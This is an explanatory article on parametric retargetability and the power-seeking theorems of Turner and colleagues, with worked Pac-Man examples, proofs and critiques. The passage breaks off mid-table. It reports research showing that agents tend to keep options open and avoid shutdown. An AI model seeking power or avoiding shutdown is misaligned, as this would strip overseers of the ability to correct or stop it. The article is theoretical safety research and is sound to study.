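# Parametric Retargetability: When Changing a Parameter Redirects a Decision Procedure

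## The informal idea of redirecting a decision procedure, and where the formal one came from

Some decision procedures are parametrically retargetable, meaning that rearranging one of their inputs, usually the one that encodes a goal, moves their choices from one set of outcomes to another. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) defined this property in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and used it to argue that many kinds of artificial agent, not only perfectly rational ones, would tend to seek power. The informal idea is older than their definition and can be explained without mathematics.

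### A robot, a ball and a tree

Alex Flint described the informal version in the essay *The ground of optimization*. For example, a robot might have the job of moving a vase to a location stored in a few registers of its memory. Overwriting those registers makes the robot carry the vase somewhere else, and it handles obstacles on the way as well as it did before. A ball rolling into a valley also ends up in a predictable place from many starting points, but sending it to a different place would require digging a new valley, not just making a tiny change to the ball or the existing valley.

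Flint's notion of retargetability belongs to a broader account of optimization. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting configurations, even when something disturbs it. The ball in the valley is an optimizing system, and so is a building site with a team of builders and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it back up the next day. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest.

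Flint then asks whether a microscopic change could make such a system optimize toward a different set of targets. The more easily such a change can do this, the more retargetable the system is. A tree is Flint's intermediate case. It grows toward its full size even if it loses leaves and branches. Its genetic code is physically minute, but changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the code in all of its cells at once.

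A small change to a program can leave its target unchanged, give it a new target, or break it. Flint discusses a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts the guess in the direction that shrinks the error (*x*² − 2)². The program is robust to changes in the guess: if someone overwrites it in the middle of a run, the program still converges on 1.41421. Replacing the 2 in the error formula with a 3, and adjusting the slope calculation to match, makes the program converge just as reliably on the square root of three. Flint does not discuss this second edit, but it fits the definition of retargeting exactly. Deleting a bracket stops the program from running.

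The same distinction applies to a robot that guides a ball to the bottom of a valley. Many microscopic changes to the robot's memory would leave it inert, but flipping the sign on a few critical computations would make it guide the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suggests that changes like the sign flip may point to something close to the concept of an agent. They are also useful in practice, since anyone who finds the right one can turn the system toward their own goals.

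### Parameters, outcomes and policies

Turner and Tadepalli study *decision procedures*, which are more abstract than physical systems. A decision procedure is anything that takes a setting of some input, called its *parameter* and written θ, and returns a choice or a probability for each possible choice. The parameter need not describe a goal. For example, one of their toy procedures takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks one set of outcomes if the number is 1 and another set otherwise. *f*(*X* | θ) is the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome from the set *X* when its parameter is set to θ.

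Their main illustration is a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once, and if he goes right, he survives and can finish with either a cherry or an apple. This gives two sets of outcomes to compare. The set *A* contains only death, and *B* contains the two fruits.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose it assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. These preferences are odd but mathematically allowed. A procedure that always picks the outcome with the highest utility takes the utility function as its parameter θ. With these numbers, it sends Pac-Man into the ghost, so *f*(*A* | θ) = 1 and *f*(*B* | θ) = 0.

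A *permutation* relabels the outcomes, which reassigns the same three utilities among them. Swapping death with the cherry gives death utility 5 and the cherry 10, and leaves the apple at 0. Pac-Man still follows the rule "pick the highest", but now turns right and goes for the cherry. In the formal theory, this swap has the same role as the memory registers in Flint's robot.

When chance is involved, an agent cannot always choose a particular outcome, so it chooses among the *outcome lotteries* it can bring about. An outcome lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of the cherry or the apple. A certain outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1 and the others 0. In the order death, cherry, apple, the even-chance lottery is (0, ½, ½), and its expected utility under the original utility function is 0 × 10 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. If the same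 permutation is applied to both the lottery and the utility function, the expected utility does not change. For example, swapping death with the cherry turns the lottery into (½, 0, ½), an even chance of death or the apple, and its expected utility under the swapped utility function is again 2.5.

Most agents in this literature act over many steps, so describing them takes a few more terms. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. For example, "turn right whenever there is a ghost on the left" could be part of a policy. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state the agent passes through, not only to the final outcome. It might, for example, give one point for every time step that Pac-Man spends in a particular corner of the maze.

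The standard setting for both is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. In Pac-Man, a state is a complete arrangement of the board and an action is a move. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent usually discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

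### From optimal policies to retargetable procedures

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner traced the formal property back to attainable utility preservation, a method for stopping agents from doing collateral damage. The method subtracts a penalty from the task reward whenever the agent changes its ability to achieve a set of other, randomly generated goals. In one experiment, the agent could reach its destination by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer path around the box. The penalty discourages pushing the box into the corner, without the designer having to specify anything about boxes.

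Turner could not say at first why this should work, because random goals have no evident connection to the things people want an agent to leave intact. One intuitive answer was that a dead agent can achieve none of its possible goals, so abilities tend to rise and fall together, but Turner had no formal answer when writing up the method in 2019. The search for one led to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021).

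That work was also relevant to an older dispute about whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals were. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each suggested that they would, because power helps with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that people who argue this are reading human drives into machines. Turner and colleagues proved that, in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, it is optimal under most reward functions to keep options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. They defined power roughly as an agent's ability to achieve goals from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

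The theorem covered only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent fully observes. Turner and colleagues noted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and they left suboptimal policies to future work. This was a large gap, because a critic could accept the proof and still object that it applied to agents nobody knows how to build.

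In the AXRP interview, Turner called optimal policies "pretty unrealistic in real world settings" and mentioned unpublished work in which the same tendencies appeared without them. An argument from the same conversation suggests why the tendencies might not depend on optimality. If dying to the first ghost is the best possible ending under some reward function, swapping its reward with the reward for dying on level 53 makes it best to stay alive long enough to reach that level. The argument depends on the swap changing what the agent does, but it is much less clear that the agent has to be any good at maximizing reward.

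Turner pursued that thought between the two papers, using *satisficers*, agents that choose at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 3 and the first utility function, where death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the satisficer picks death half the time and the cherry half the time, so it does not maximize anything. If death and the apple swap utilities, only the two fruits reach the threshold, and the satisficer never picks death. Permuting the utilities can push a satisficer toward the fruit much as it pushes a maximizer, though less sharply.

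Turner concluded that the earlier result had depended on retargetability, and that optimality was just one way of having it. Turner took the term from Flint but dropped the condition that the change be microscopic, requiring only that it fall on a single parameter of the procedure, whatever its physical size. This allows much larger changes than overwriting a few memory registers. In a world with a million outcomes, a permutation of the utility function may reassign the value of every outcome and still count as a change to one parameter.

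By June 2022, Turner (2022) was reporting power-seeking incentives "under a wide range of decision-making procedures". Turner and Tadepalli's paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year, stated the idea in general form. It defines retargetability (roughly, some permutation turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*) and proves a theorem about how many settings must then favour *B*. Neither the definition nor the theorem involves optimality. The theorem does not assume a finite environment either, although Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to infinite environments that the agent only partly observes. To show the idea at a larger scale than Pac-Man's fork, they analysed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known among AI researchers for rarely rewarding the player.

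Philosophers have since examined both the mathematics and the conclusions drawn from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats most later power-seeking theorems as descendants of the 2021 model. Thorstad argues that the 2021 result fails to show that artificial agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and expects many of the objections to apply to the later theorems too. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), uses finite decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. Tarsney concludes that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options, so knowing that the agent tends to seek power doesn't help predict what it will do. Such knowledge is more useful for prediction when the agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

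Getting from a swap of utilities in Pac-Man to a forecast about real AI systems takes several steps, and any of them could fail. The most tractable steps are mathematical, and they involve working out what a permutation has to do, how large a majority of settings it then guarantees, and which decision rules besides maximizing and satisficing have the property. It is less obvious that landing in a larger set of outcomes amounts to having power in any ordinary sense. Many modern AI systems are also produced by training and do not consult a utility function they were given, so it matters whether training itself can count as a decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter. Designers do not pick reward functions at random, so a fact about most settings may be weak evidence about the setting they choose. Finally, the formal definition no longer requires the change to be small, so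 it might not preserve Flint's original contrast between the vase robot and the ball.

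## The formal definition and the counting theorem

There are six ways to distribute the utilities 10, 5 and 0 among death, the cherry and the apple. A procedure that always picks the outcome with the highest utility responds to them as follows:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | *A* |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | *A* |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | *B* |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | *B* |
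| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | *B* |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | *B* |

Pac-Man turns right in four of the six cases, because a fruit has utility 10 in those four. Any three different utilities would give the same four-to-two split.

Turner and Tadepalli extended this count to cases with too many rearrangements to check one by one. With 20 outcomes, for example, a utility function can have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. But it may take only a few lines to prove that certain swaps always redirect the procedure, and the theorem shows that such swaps guarantee a majority.

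### What "most settings" means

The *orbit* of a parameter setting θ is the set of all settings φ·θ, where φ is any permutation and φ·θ is the result of applying it to θ. The table above lists the whole orbit of (10, 5, 0), with the utilities in the order death, cherry, apple. An orbit is smaller when some outcomes have equal utilities. The orbit of (10, 0, 0) has three members, and the orbit of (0, 0, 0) has one. Every setting belongs to exactly one orbit. The settings (10, 5, 0) and (10, 6, 0) are in different orbits because no relabelling turns a 5 into a 6.

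A setting *favours B* if *f*(*B* | θ) > *f*(*A* | θ), and favours *A* if the inequality goes the other way. Favouring *B* does not mean choosing it for certain, and probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are enough. A procedure has an orbit-level tendency toward *B* with factor *n* if, in every orbit,

(number of settings that favour *B*) ≥ *n* × (number of settings that favour *A*).

This holds for the maximizer with *n* = 2. In the orbit of (10, 5, 0), it favours the fruits at four settings and death at two, and 4 ≥ 2 × 2. In the orbit of (10, 0, 0), the counts are two and one, and 2 ≥ 2 × 1. In the orbit of (10, 10, 0), a maximizer that flips a coin between tied outcomes is equally likely to choose death or a fruit at two settings and favours the fruits at the third, (0, 10, 10), so the counts are one and zero, and 1 ≥ 2 × 0.

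The numbers *f*(*A* | θ) and *f*(*B* | θ) are usually probabilities, but Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the same relation to any two functions that assign a real number to each setting.

The requirement is strict, because a single orbit in which *A* leads violates it, but it does not predict what happens at any one setting. With (10, 5, 0), Pac-Man runs into the ghost every time, although he avoids it under four of the other five arrangements. Thorstad makes the same point about the 2021 theorems, arguing that an agent maximizes its own values, not permuted versions of them.

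### Redirecting with one permutation, or with several

A procedure is *simply retargetable* from *A* to *B* if there is one permutation φ such that, whenever θ favours *A*, φ·θ favours *B*. For the maximizer, φ can be the swap of death and the cherry, because whenever death has strictly the highest utility, the swap gives the highest utility to the cherry.

The same φ has to work for every setting that favours *A*. If each setting could have its own permutation, a procedure that favours death in five of the six arrangements would qualify, because for each of the five, some permutation turns it into the sixth. It doesn't qualify under the actual definition, because no single permutation can turn five different settings into the same one.

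Simple retargetability guarantees only that at least as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. In the Pac-Man example, the majority is larger, and two swaps redirect the decision, one for each fruit. Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether several redirecting permutations guarantee a proportionally larger majority. They do if the permutations meet some further conditions.

Let Θ (capital theta) be the set of allowed parameter settings. If Θ leaves out part of an orbit, only the members inside Θ count. A procedure is *n-retargetable* from *A* to *B* if, for each orbit, there are *n* permutations φ₁, …, φₙ such that:

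1. **They all redirect.** If a setting θ in the orbit favours *A*, then φᵢ·θ favours *B* for every *i*.
2. **They stay inside Θ.** If θ favours *A*, then φᵢ·θ is an allowed setting for every *i*.
3. **Their results never coincide.** If θ and θ′ both favour *A* (they may be the same setting), then φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever *i* ≠ *j*.

The maximizer is 2-retargetable via the death–cherry and death–apple swaps. They turn (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). All four results are distinct and favour the fruits. The same holds in every other orbit, because the death–cherry swap always moves the highest utility from death to the cherry, and the death–apple swap moves it to the apple.

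The requirement to stay inside Θ matters when Θ contains only part of an orbit. Suppose Pac-Man's designers consider only utility functions that give the apple 0. Only two of the six arrangements remain, (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0). Swapping death and cherry still works, but swapping death and apple turns (10, 5, 0) into (0, 5, 10), which is not allowed. One remaining setting favours death and the other favours the cherry, so the two-to-one majority is gone. If the designers instead allowed only (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), both settings would favour death, and no permutation could change the choice while staying inside Θ.

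*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a less artificial case. Its Θ contains only the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Moving the rewards of states that the agent visited in training could take a reward function out of this set, so the paper uses only swaps between states that the agent had never visited, which leave its training rewards unchanged.

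The ban on coinciding results prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli give an example with utilities 1, 2 and 3, in which a made-up procedure favours death at (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and favours the fruits at the other three arrangements. The death–cherry swap turns all three death-favouring settings into fruit-favouring ones, and so does the death–apple swap. But both swaps produce the same three settings. For example, the death–cherry swap turns (1, 3, 2) into (3, 1, 2), and the death–apple swap turns (2, 1, 3) into (3, 1, 2). Adding up the results of the two swaps would count each of these settings twice and give the fruits a two-to-one majority, although the orbit splits three to three.

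### The theorem and its proof

Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem (theorem 3.6 in their paper) is that if a procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B*, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

To prove it, take any orbit. Let *O*_A be the set of its allowed settings that favour *A*, and let *O*_B be the set of those that favour *B*.

Applying φ₁ to any setting in *O*_A gives a setting in the same orbit, because two permutations in a row amount to a single permutation. The resulting setting is allowed, by condition 2, and favours *B*, by condition 1, so it belongs to *O*_B.

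The permutation φ₁ also turns different settings into different results, because it can be undone, and undoing it cannot lead from one result back to two settings. The set of results, written φ₁·*O*_A, therefore has as many members as *O*_A, and it lies inside *O*_B.

The same reasoning applies to φ₂ and all the others, which gives *n* sets inside *O*_B, each as large as *O*_A. By condition 3, no setting belongs to more than one of them. Their sizes therefore add up:

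|*O*_B| ≥ |φ₁·*O*_A| + … + |φₙ·*O*_A| = *n* × |*O*_A|.

Since the orbit was arbitrary, the inequality holds in all of them, which completes the proof.

In the Pac-Man table, *O*_A contains (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). The death–cherry swap produces (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and the death–apple swap produces (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four make up all of *O*_B, so the bound is exact here. When *n* = 1, there is no second permutation whose results could coincide with the first's, so condition 3 holds automatically, and the theorem gives the weaker guarantee for simply retargetable procedures.

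The proof does not use utilities, probabilities or the sizes of *A* and *B*. For example, the earlier toy procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks *A* if the number is 1 and *B* otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five permutations with five different results, so the procedure is 5-retargetable, and five of its six settings favour *B*. This holds whether *A* contains one outcome and *B* a million, or the reverse.

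So the theorem alone does not imply that a procedure tends to choose from larger sets of outcomes. Any link between the size of a set and the size of the majority must come from how the procedure responds to its parameter. The maximizer has such a link. If death is on one side of the fork and *k* fruits are on the other, death can swap places with each fruit in turn, so the factor is *k*.

### Ties and the fraction *n*/(*n* + 1)

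A factor of *n* seems to mean that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings in an orbit favour *B*. That is nearly right, but the definition leaves out settings at which *A* and *B* are equally probable. Suppose that *a* settings in an orbit favour *A*, *b* favour *B* and *t* are ties. The theorem gives *b* ≥ *na*, so *b* + *t* ≥ *na* as well. Adding *n*(*b* + *t*) to both sides gives

(*n* + 1)(*b* + *t*) ≥ *n*(*a* + *b* + *t*), and therefore (*b* + *t*)/(*a* + *b* + *t*) ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1).

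*B* is at least as probable as *A* in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings. This fraction includes ties, so the fraction in which *B* is strictly more probable can be much smaller.

For the satisficer with a threshold of 3, only a third of the settings strictly favour the fruits, and none favour death. At four of the six arrangements, death and one fruit both reach the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to pick either. Only the fruits reach it at the other two, (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10). Turner and Tadepalli state in a caption that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour *B* for each of the four decision rules in their table, including this satisficer. This is inconsistent with their own numbers for the satisficer, but it doesn't affect the theorem. Krakovna and Kramar also don't account for ties when they conclude that for *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in their set the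 agent "will choose to avoid shutdown".

A procedure can have the formal property without responding to its parameter, because the conditions hold automatically if no setting favours *A*. For example, a procedure that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random chooses a fruit with probability 2/3 at every setting, so it is *n*-retargetable for every *n*. Turner and Tadepalli call a similar random chooser trivially retargetable. A procedure that always picks death is also trivially retargetable from *B* to *A*, though not from *A* to *B*.

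### A majority without *n*-retargetability

The theorem does not work in reverse, because a procedure can favour *B* by two to one without being 2-retargetable. Suppose a procedure favours death at exactly two arrangements, (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Moving the last value of the first arrangement to the front gives the second. The procedure favours the fruits at the other four arrangements, so *B* leads by four to two.

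Apart from the permutation that changes nothing, there are five candidates for redirecting this procedure:

| Permutation | (10, 5, 0) becomes | (0, 10, 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap death and cherry | (5, 10, 0) | (10, 0, 5) |
| Swap death and apple | (0, 5, 10) | (5, 10, 0) |
| Swap cherry and apple | (10, 0, 5) | (0, 5, 10) |
| Move all values one place right | (0, 10, 5), still favours death | (5, 0, 10) |
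| Move all values one place left | (5, 0, 10) | (10, 5, 0), still favours death |

Cycling the values in either direction fails because one of the two settings that favour death still favours it afterwards. Each of the three swaps redirects both settings, but any two swaps have a result in common. For example, swapping death with cherry and swapping death with apple can both produce (5, 10, 0). No pair of permutations therefore meets condition 3, and the procedure is only 1-retargetable. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many settings favour other outcomes as favour death, while the actual count is four to two.

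The definition requires the same permutations throughout an orbit because, if each setting could have its own, the definition would just restate the theorem's conclusion. With separate permutations, the death–cherry and death–apple swaps could redirect (10, 5, 0), while the death–cherry swap and the move to the right could redirect (0, 10, 5), giving four different results. But some permutation links any two members of an orbit, so whenever *B* leads by a factor of *n*, one could assign *n* separate *B*-favouring settings to each *A*-favouring one and call the result retargeting. Requiring the same permutations means that the definition misses some majorities, so showing that a procedure is not *n*-retargetable does not show that its majority is smaller than *n* to one.

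### Settings that no permutation changes

If every outcome has utility 0, permuting the utilities changes nothing, so a procedure that favours *A* at (0, 0, 0) cannot be retargetable from *A* to *B*. The theorem's conclusion also fails, because the orbit's only member favours *A*.

This depends on how a procedure breaks ties. A maximizer that picks at random among tied outcomes chooses a fruit with probability 2/3 at (0, 0, 0), which causes no problem. But if it breaks ties by turning left, it runs into the ghost, and this single setting is enough to disqualify it.

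Partial ties also prevent the same left-turning maximizer from having the tendency. With utilities 5, 5 and 0, it chooses death at (5, 5, 0) and (5, 0, 5), where death ties for first place, and a fruit only at (0, 5, 5), so *A* leads by two to one in this orbit. *B* still leads by four to two in every orbit with three different utilities, but the definition requires it to lead in every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli had to deal with this in their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. In one case, a learning algorithm trains an agent rewarded for the items it holds at the end, and they ask whether the agent leaves the first room. They assume that every kind of item has a different positive reward. Otherwise, the rewards could all be equal, and they expect the algorithm's built-in biases would then produce an agent that stays in the first room.

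Leaving such settings out of Θ restores the property but narrows the claim. This excludes very little if utilities can take any real value, because exact ties are rare. It excludes more when rewards take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, because ties for first place are then common.

### Majorities and margins

The definition counts settings without considering how strongly each one favours *A* or *B*. Suppose that a procedure picks death with certainty at (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), and picks a fruit with probability 0.51 at the other four arrangements. The death–cherry and death–apple swaps meet all three conditions in this orbit, and most settings favour *B*, by four to two. But the average probability of death over the six settings is

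(2 × 1 + 4 × 0.49)/6 = 0.66.

With a setting drawn at random from the six, Pac-Man would die about two-thirds of the time, even though the procedure "tends" to choose a fruit in the theorem's sense.

The problem also appears when the parameter is a probability distribution over utility functions, which Turner and Tadepalli allow. Permuting a distribution means relabelling the outcomes in all of its utility functions at once. If each of the six arrangements has probability 1/6, this only swaps equally likely arrangements, so the distribution stays the same. Given this distribution, the procedure picks death with probability 0.66, so it favours *A* at a setting that no permutation changes. A procedure can therefore be 2-retargetable when θ is a utility function but not retargetable at all when θ is a distribution. Most of the results about particular decision rules avoid this problem because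 Turner and Tadepalli prove them directly for distributions.

The commenter paulom proposed a fix under Turner's post about the paper. A procedure is *scalar-retargetable* from *A* to *B* if some permutation σ redirects each choice with at least the original margin. That is, whenever *f*(*A* | θ) − *f*(*B* | θ) = *c* > 0, the permuted setting must satisfy *f*(*B* | σ·θ) − *f*(*A* | σ·θ) ≥ *c*.

It follows that *B* is at least as probable as *A* on average over every orbit. σ pairs each setting that favours *A* with one where *B*'s lead is at least as large as *A*'s lead was at the first. No setting appears in two pairs, and *B* is at least as probable as *A* at every unpaired setting.

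The maximizer passes this test in the orbit of (10, 5, 0), because its margin is 1 in both directions. The procedure that picks a fruit with probability 0.51 fails, because its margin is 1 at the settings where it favours death but only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 where it favours the fruits.

The comment also suggests a version with *n* permutations, meant to show that the total for *B* is at least *n* times the total for *A*. On the natural reading, this does not hold for probabilities in general. Suppose a procedure picks death with probability 0.6 at (1, 0, 0) and with probability 0.4 at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two swaps redirect it, each by a margin of 0.2. Across the three settings, the probabilities of choosing a fruit (*B*) total 1.6 and those of choosing death (*A*) total 1.4, which is far from two to one. The factor of *n* applies to the margins instead. *B* leads by 0.2 at two settings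 and *A* leads by 0.2 at one, so *B*'s leads total twice *A*'s.

Ignoring margins has another consequence, which paulom also pointed out. Majorities over an orbit do not always produce a ranking. In the following example, adapted from the same comment, a parameter with three settings determines the probabilities of three sets of outcomes, *X*, *Y* and *Z*:

| Setting | *X* | *Y* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
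| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

*X* is more probable than *Y* at settings 2 and 3, *Y* is more probable than *Z* at settings 1 and 3, and *Z* is more probable than *X* at settings 1 and 2. Each comparison comes out two to one, and the procedure is 2-retargetable from *Y* to *X*, from *Z* to *Y* and from *X* to *Z*. The theorem applies correctly to each pair, but the three results together form a cycle. Averaged over the three settings, each set has probability 1/3.

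A circle needs at least three sets, so the problem matters to anyone who wants to say which of several courses of action a procedure tends to prefer overall. In *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a later post about which information different agents would choose to keep, paulom gave up the "most" relation for this reason and compared averages instead. Each option has a single average, so averages always produce a ranking. When every probability is 0 or 1, counting settings and comparing averages agree about which of two sets is ahead, so a circle can arise only for procedures that leave something to chance.

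### Retargetability in one direction

A procedure can be retargetable from *A* to *B* without being retargetable from *B* to *A*. For the maximizer, the reverse direction would require one permutation that turns all four fruit-favouring arrangements into death-favouring ones. This is impossible because there are only two death-favouring arrangements, and a permutation never turns two different arrangements into the same one.

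More generally, if a procedure is retargetable in both directions, the theorem applies both ways and the two counts must be equal in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli explain the one-way result for Pac-Man by noting that *B* has two outcomes and *A* has one. This explanation is right for a maximizer, but in general the result depends on the number of settings, not the number of outcomes. The made-up procedure that splits three to three chooses between the same one death and two fruits, yet it is retargetable in both directions within its orbit because any swap reverses its preference.

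It is still easy to steer the maximizer toward death. A designer who wants Pac-Man to die only has to give death the highest utility, and for any setting that favours a fruit, some swap produces one that favours death. The asymmetry appears when someone has to choose a permutation without knowing the exact setting. If they know only that it favours death, they can swap the utilities of death and the cherry and be certain that Pac-Man will eat the cherry. But no single permutation is certain to send him into the ghost if they know only that the setting favours a fruit.

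## Which decision rules are retargetable

Finding permutations that redirect a procedure in every orbit is tedious, even with Pac-Man's three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give a shortcut for a large class of rules. If *B* contains relabelled copies of *A*, and the rule's choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, then the relabellings give the needed permutations and the orbit-level tendency follows. This covers maximizing, satisficing, and even always taking the worst option.

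### Copies of a set

The definition of a copy uses *involutions*, which are permutations that undo themselves when applied twice. An involution swaps some outcomes in pairs and leaves the rest alone. *B* contains *n* copies of *A* if there are *n* involutions φ₁, …, φₙ such that:

1. each φᵢ turns *A* into a set *B*ᵢ that lies inside *B*, and
2. each φᵢ leaves every other copy *B*ⱼ unchanged.

At Pac-Man's fork, swapping death with cherry turns {death} into {cherry}, and swapping death with apple turns it into {apple}. Each swap leaves the other fruit unchanged, so *B* contains two copies of *A*. *B* can also contain outcomes that aren't part of any copy. If *A* had two outcomes and *B* had seven others, six of the seven could be split into three pairs. Swapping *A* with each pair would give three copies, with one outcome left over.

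In these examples every option is a certain outcome, so counting outcomes is enough. When options involve chance, counting them may not be enough. Suppose turning left still means certain death, but turning right leads to a choice of two machines. One dispenses a cherry with probability 0.7 and an apple with probability 0.3, and the other has these probabilities reversed. *B* now has two options and *A* has one, but *B* contains no copy of *A*, because relabelling outcomes can't turn a certain outcome into a random one.

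The tendency can then disappear. Suppose Pac-Man maximizes expected utility and the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0. If death has utility 10, he turns left. If death has utility 9, he still turns left, because the better machine has an expected utility of only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. He turns right only if death has utility 0. Each case covers two of the six ways to assign the utilities, so he chooses death in four of the six, even though there are more options on the right.

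How badly the tendency fails depends on how far *B* is from containing a copy. If each machine dispensed its main fruit with probability 0.99, the better one would offer at least 9.9 whenever a fruit had utility 10. Death could then win from second place only if its utility was between 9.9 and 10. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, the fruits would keep their four-to-two lead. Turner has argued that such small irregularities should not matter in practice, and in this example they matter only in a few orbits. But the theorem applies only to exact copies.

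Copies can also consist of whole courses of action. Turner and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with a small map of states. From one state, an agent can stay put forever or keep alternating between that state and a neighbour. From a second state, it can do the same two things with a different neighbour, or move to that neighbour and stay there. Swapping the two starting states, and the two neighbours, turns the first state's two options into two of the second state's three. The match would fail if moves sometimes went wrong on one side but never on the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results for arbitrary discount rates need "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries".

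Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote that, under this definition, every set contains any number of copies of itself, because the permutation that changes nothing maps the set to itself. This is harmless, since no parameter setting can make a set more probable than itself.

### Rules that depend only on expected utilities

Let *C* be the menu, the set of outcome lotteries the agent can choose from. A rule is *EU-determined* if the probability that it chooses something from a set *X* depends only on two unordered lists, the expected utilities of the options in *X* and those of the options in *C*.

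With the utility function (10, 5, 0), for example, the lists for *X* = {death} are [10] and [10, 5, 0]. After a death–cherry swap, the utility function is (5, 10, 0), and the lists for *X* = {cherry} are [10] and [5, 10, 0]. These lists contain the same utilities as before, with only the order in the second list changed. An EU-determined rule therefore chooses the cherry after the swap exactly as often as it chose death before.

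By Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13, if *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, every EU-determined rule has an orbit-level tendency toward *B* with factor *n*. The theorem also requires each φᵢ to leave the menu *C* unchanged as a whole, because otherwise the relabelled option would be compared with alternatives that the agent does not have.

The proof needs two facts about the rule:

1. **Labels make no difference.** Relabelling both the set and the utility function leaves the probability the same, so *f*(*X* | *u*) = *f*(φᵢ·*X* | φᵢ·*u*).
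2. **Adding options to a set never lowers its probability.** If *X* lies inside *Y*, then *f*(*X* | *u*) ≤ *f*(*Y* | *u*). This holds for any probability of choosing something from a set.

Suppose that a utility function *u* favours *A*. Then, for every *i*,

*f*(*B* | φᵢ·*u*) ≥ *f*(*B*ᵢ | φᵢ·*u*) = *f*(*A* | *u*) > *f*(*B* | *u*) ≥ *f*(*B*ᵢ | *u*) = *f*(*A* | φᵢ·*u*).

The two inequalities marked ≥ use the second fact, because *B*ᵢ lies inside *B*. The equalities use the first fact. The last equality also relies on φᵢ being an involution, since the same swap that turns *A* into *B*ᵢ turns *B*ᵢ back into *A*. The whole chain implies that φᵢ·*u* favours *B*, so every φᵢ redirects the rule.

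It remains to show that the permutations never produce the same setting twice. Suppose φᵢ·*u* = φⱼ·*u*′ = *v* for two different permutations and two utility functions that favour *A*. Since φⱼ turns *A* into *B*ⱼ, the first fact gives *f*(*A* | *u*′) = *f*(*B*ⱼ | *v*). But φᵢ leaves *B*ⱼ alone, so *f*(*B*ⱼ | *v*) = *f*(*B*ⱼ | *u*), which is at most *f*(*B* | *u*) and therefore less than *f*(*A* | *u*). So *A* is less probable at *u*′ than at *u*. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that *A* is less probable at *u* than at *u*′, which is a contradiction. The definition of copies includes its second clause because this step needs it.

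Every utility function is an allowed setting here, so the rule is *n*-retargetable, and the counting theorem does the rest.

EU-determined rules also satisfy a stronger condition. Each copy *B*ᵢ has the same average probability over an orbit as *A*, because φᵢ only changes the order of the settings. If the copies do not overlap, the average probability of *B* is therefore at least *n* times that of *A*. So the earlier procedure, which picked a fruit with probability 0.51 and led to death two-thirds of the time on average, cannot be EU-determined.

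### Six rules at Pac-Man's fork

Turner and Tadepalli apply this reasoning to specific rules in their proposition A.11. The table below gives the probability that each rule chooses death at the original fork when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Each of the last three columns covers two of the six arrangements.

| Rule | How it chooses | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
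| Maximizing | Takes the option with the highest expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizing | Takes the option with the lowest expected utility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
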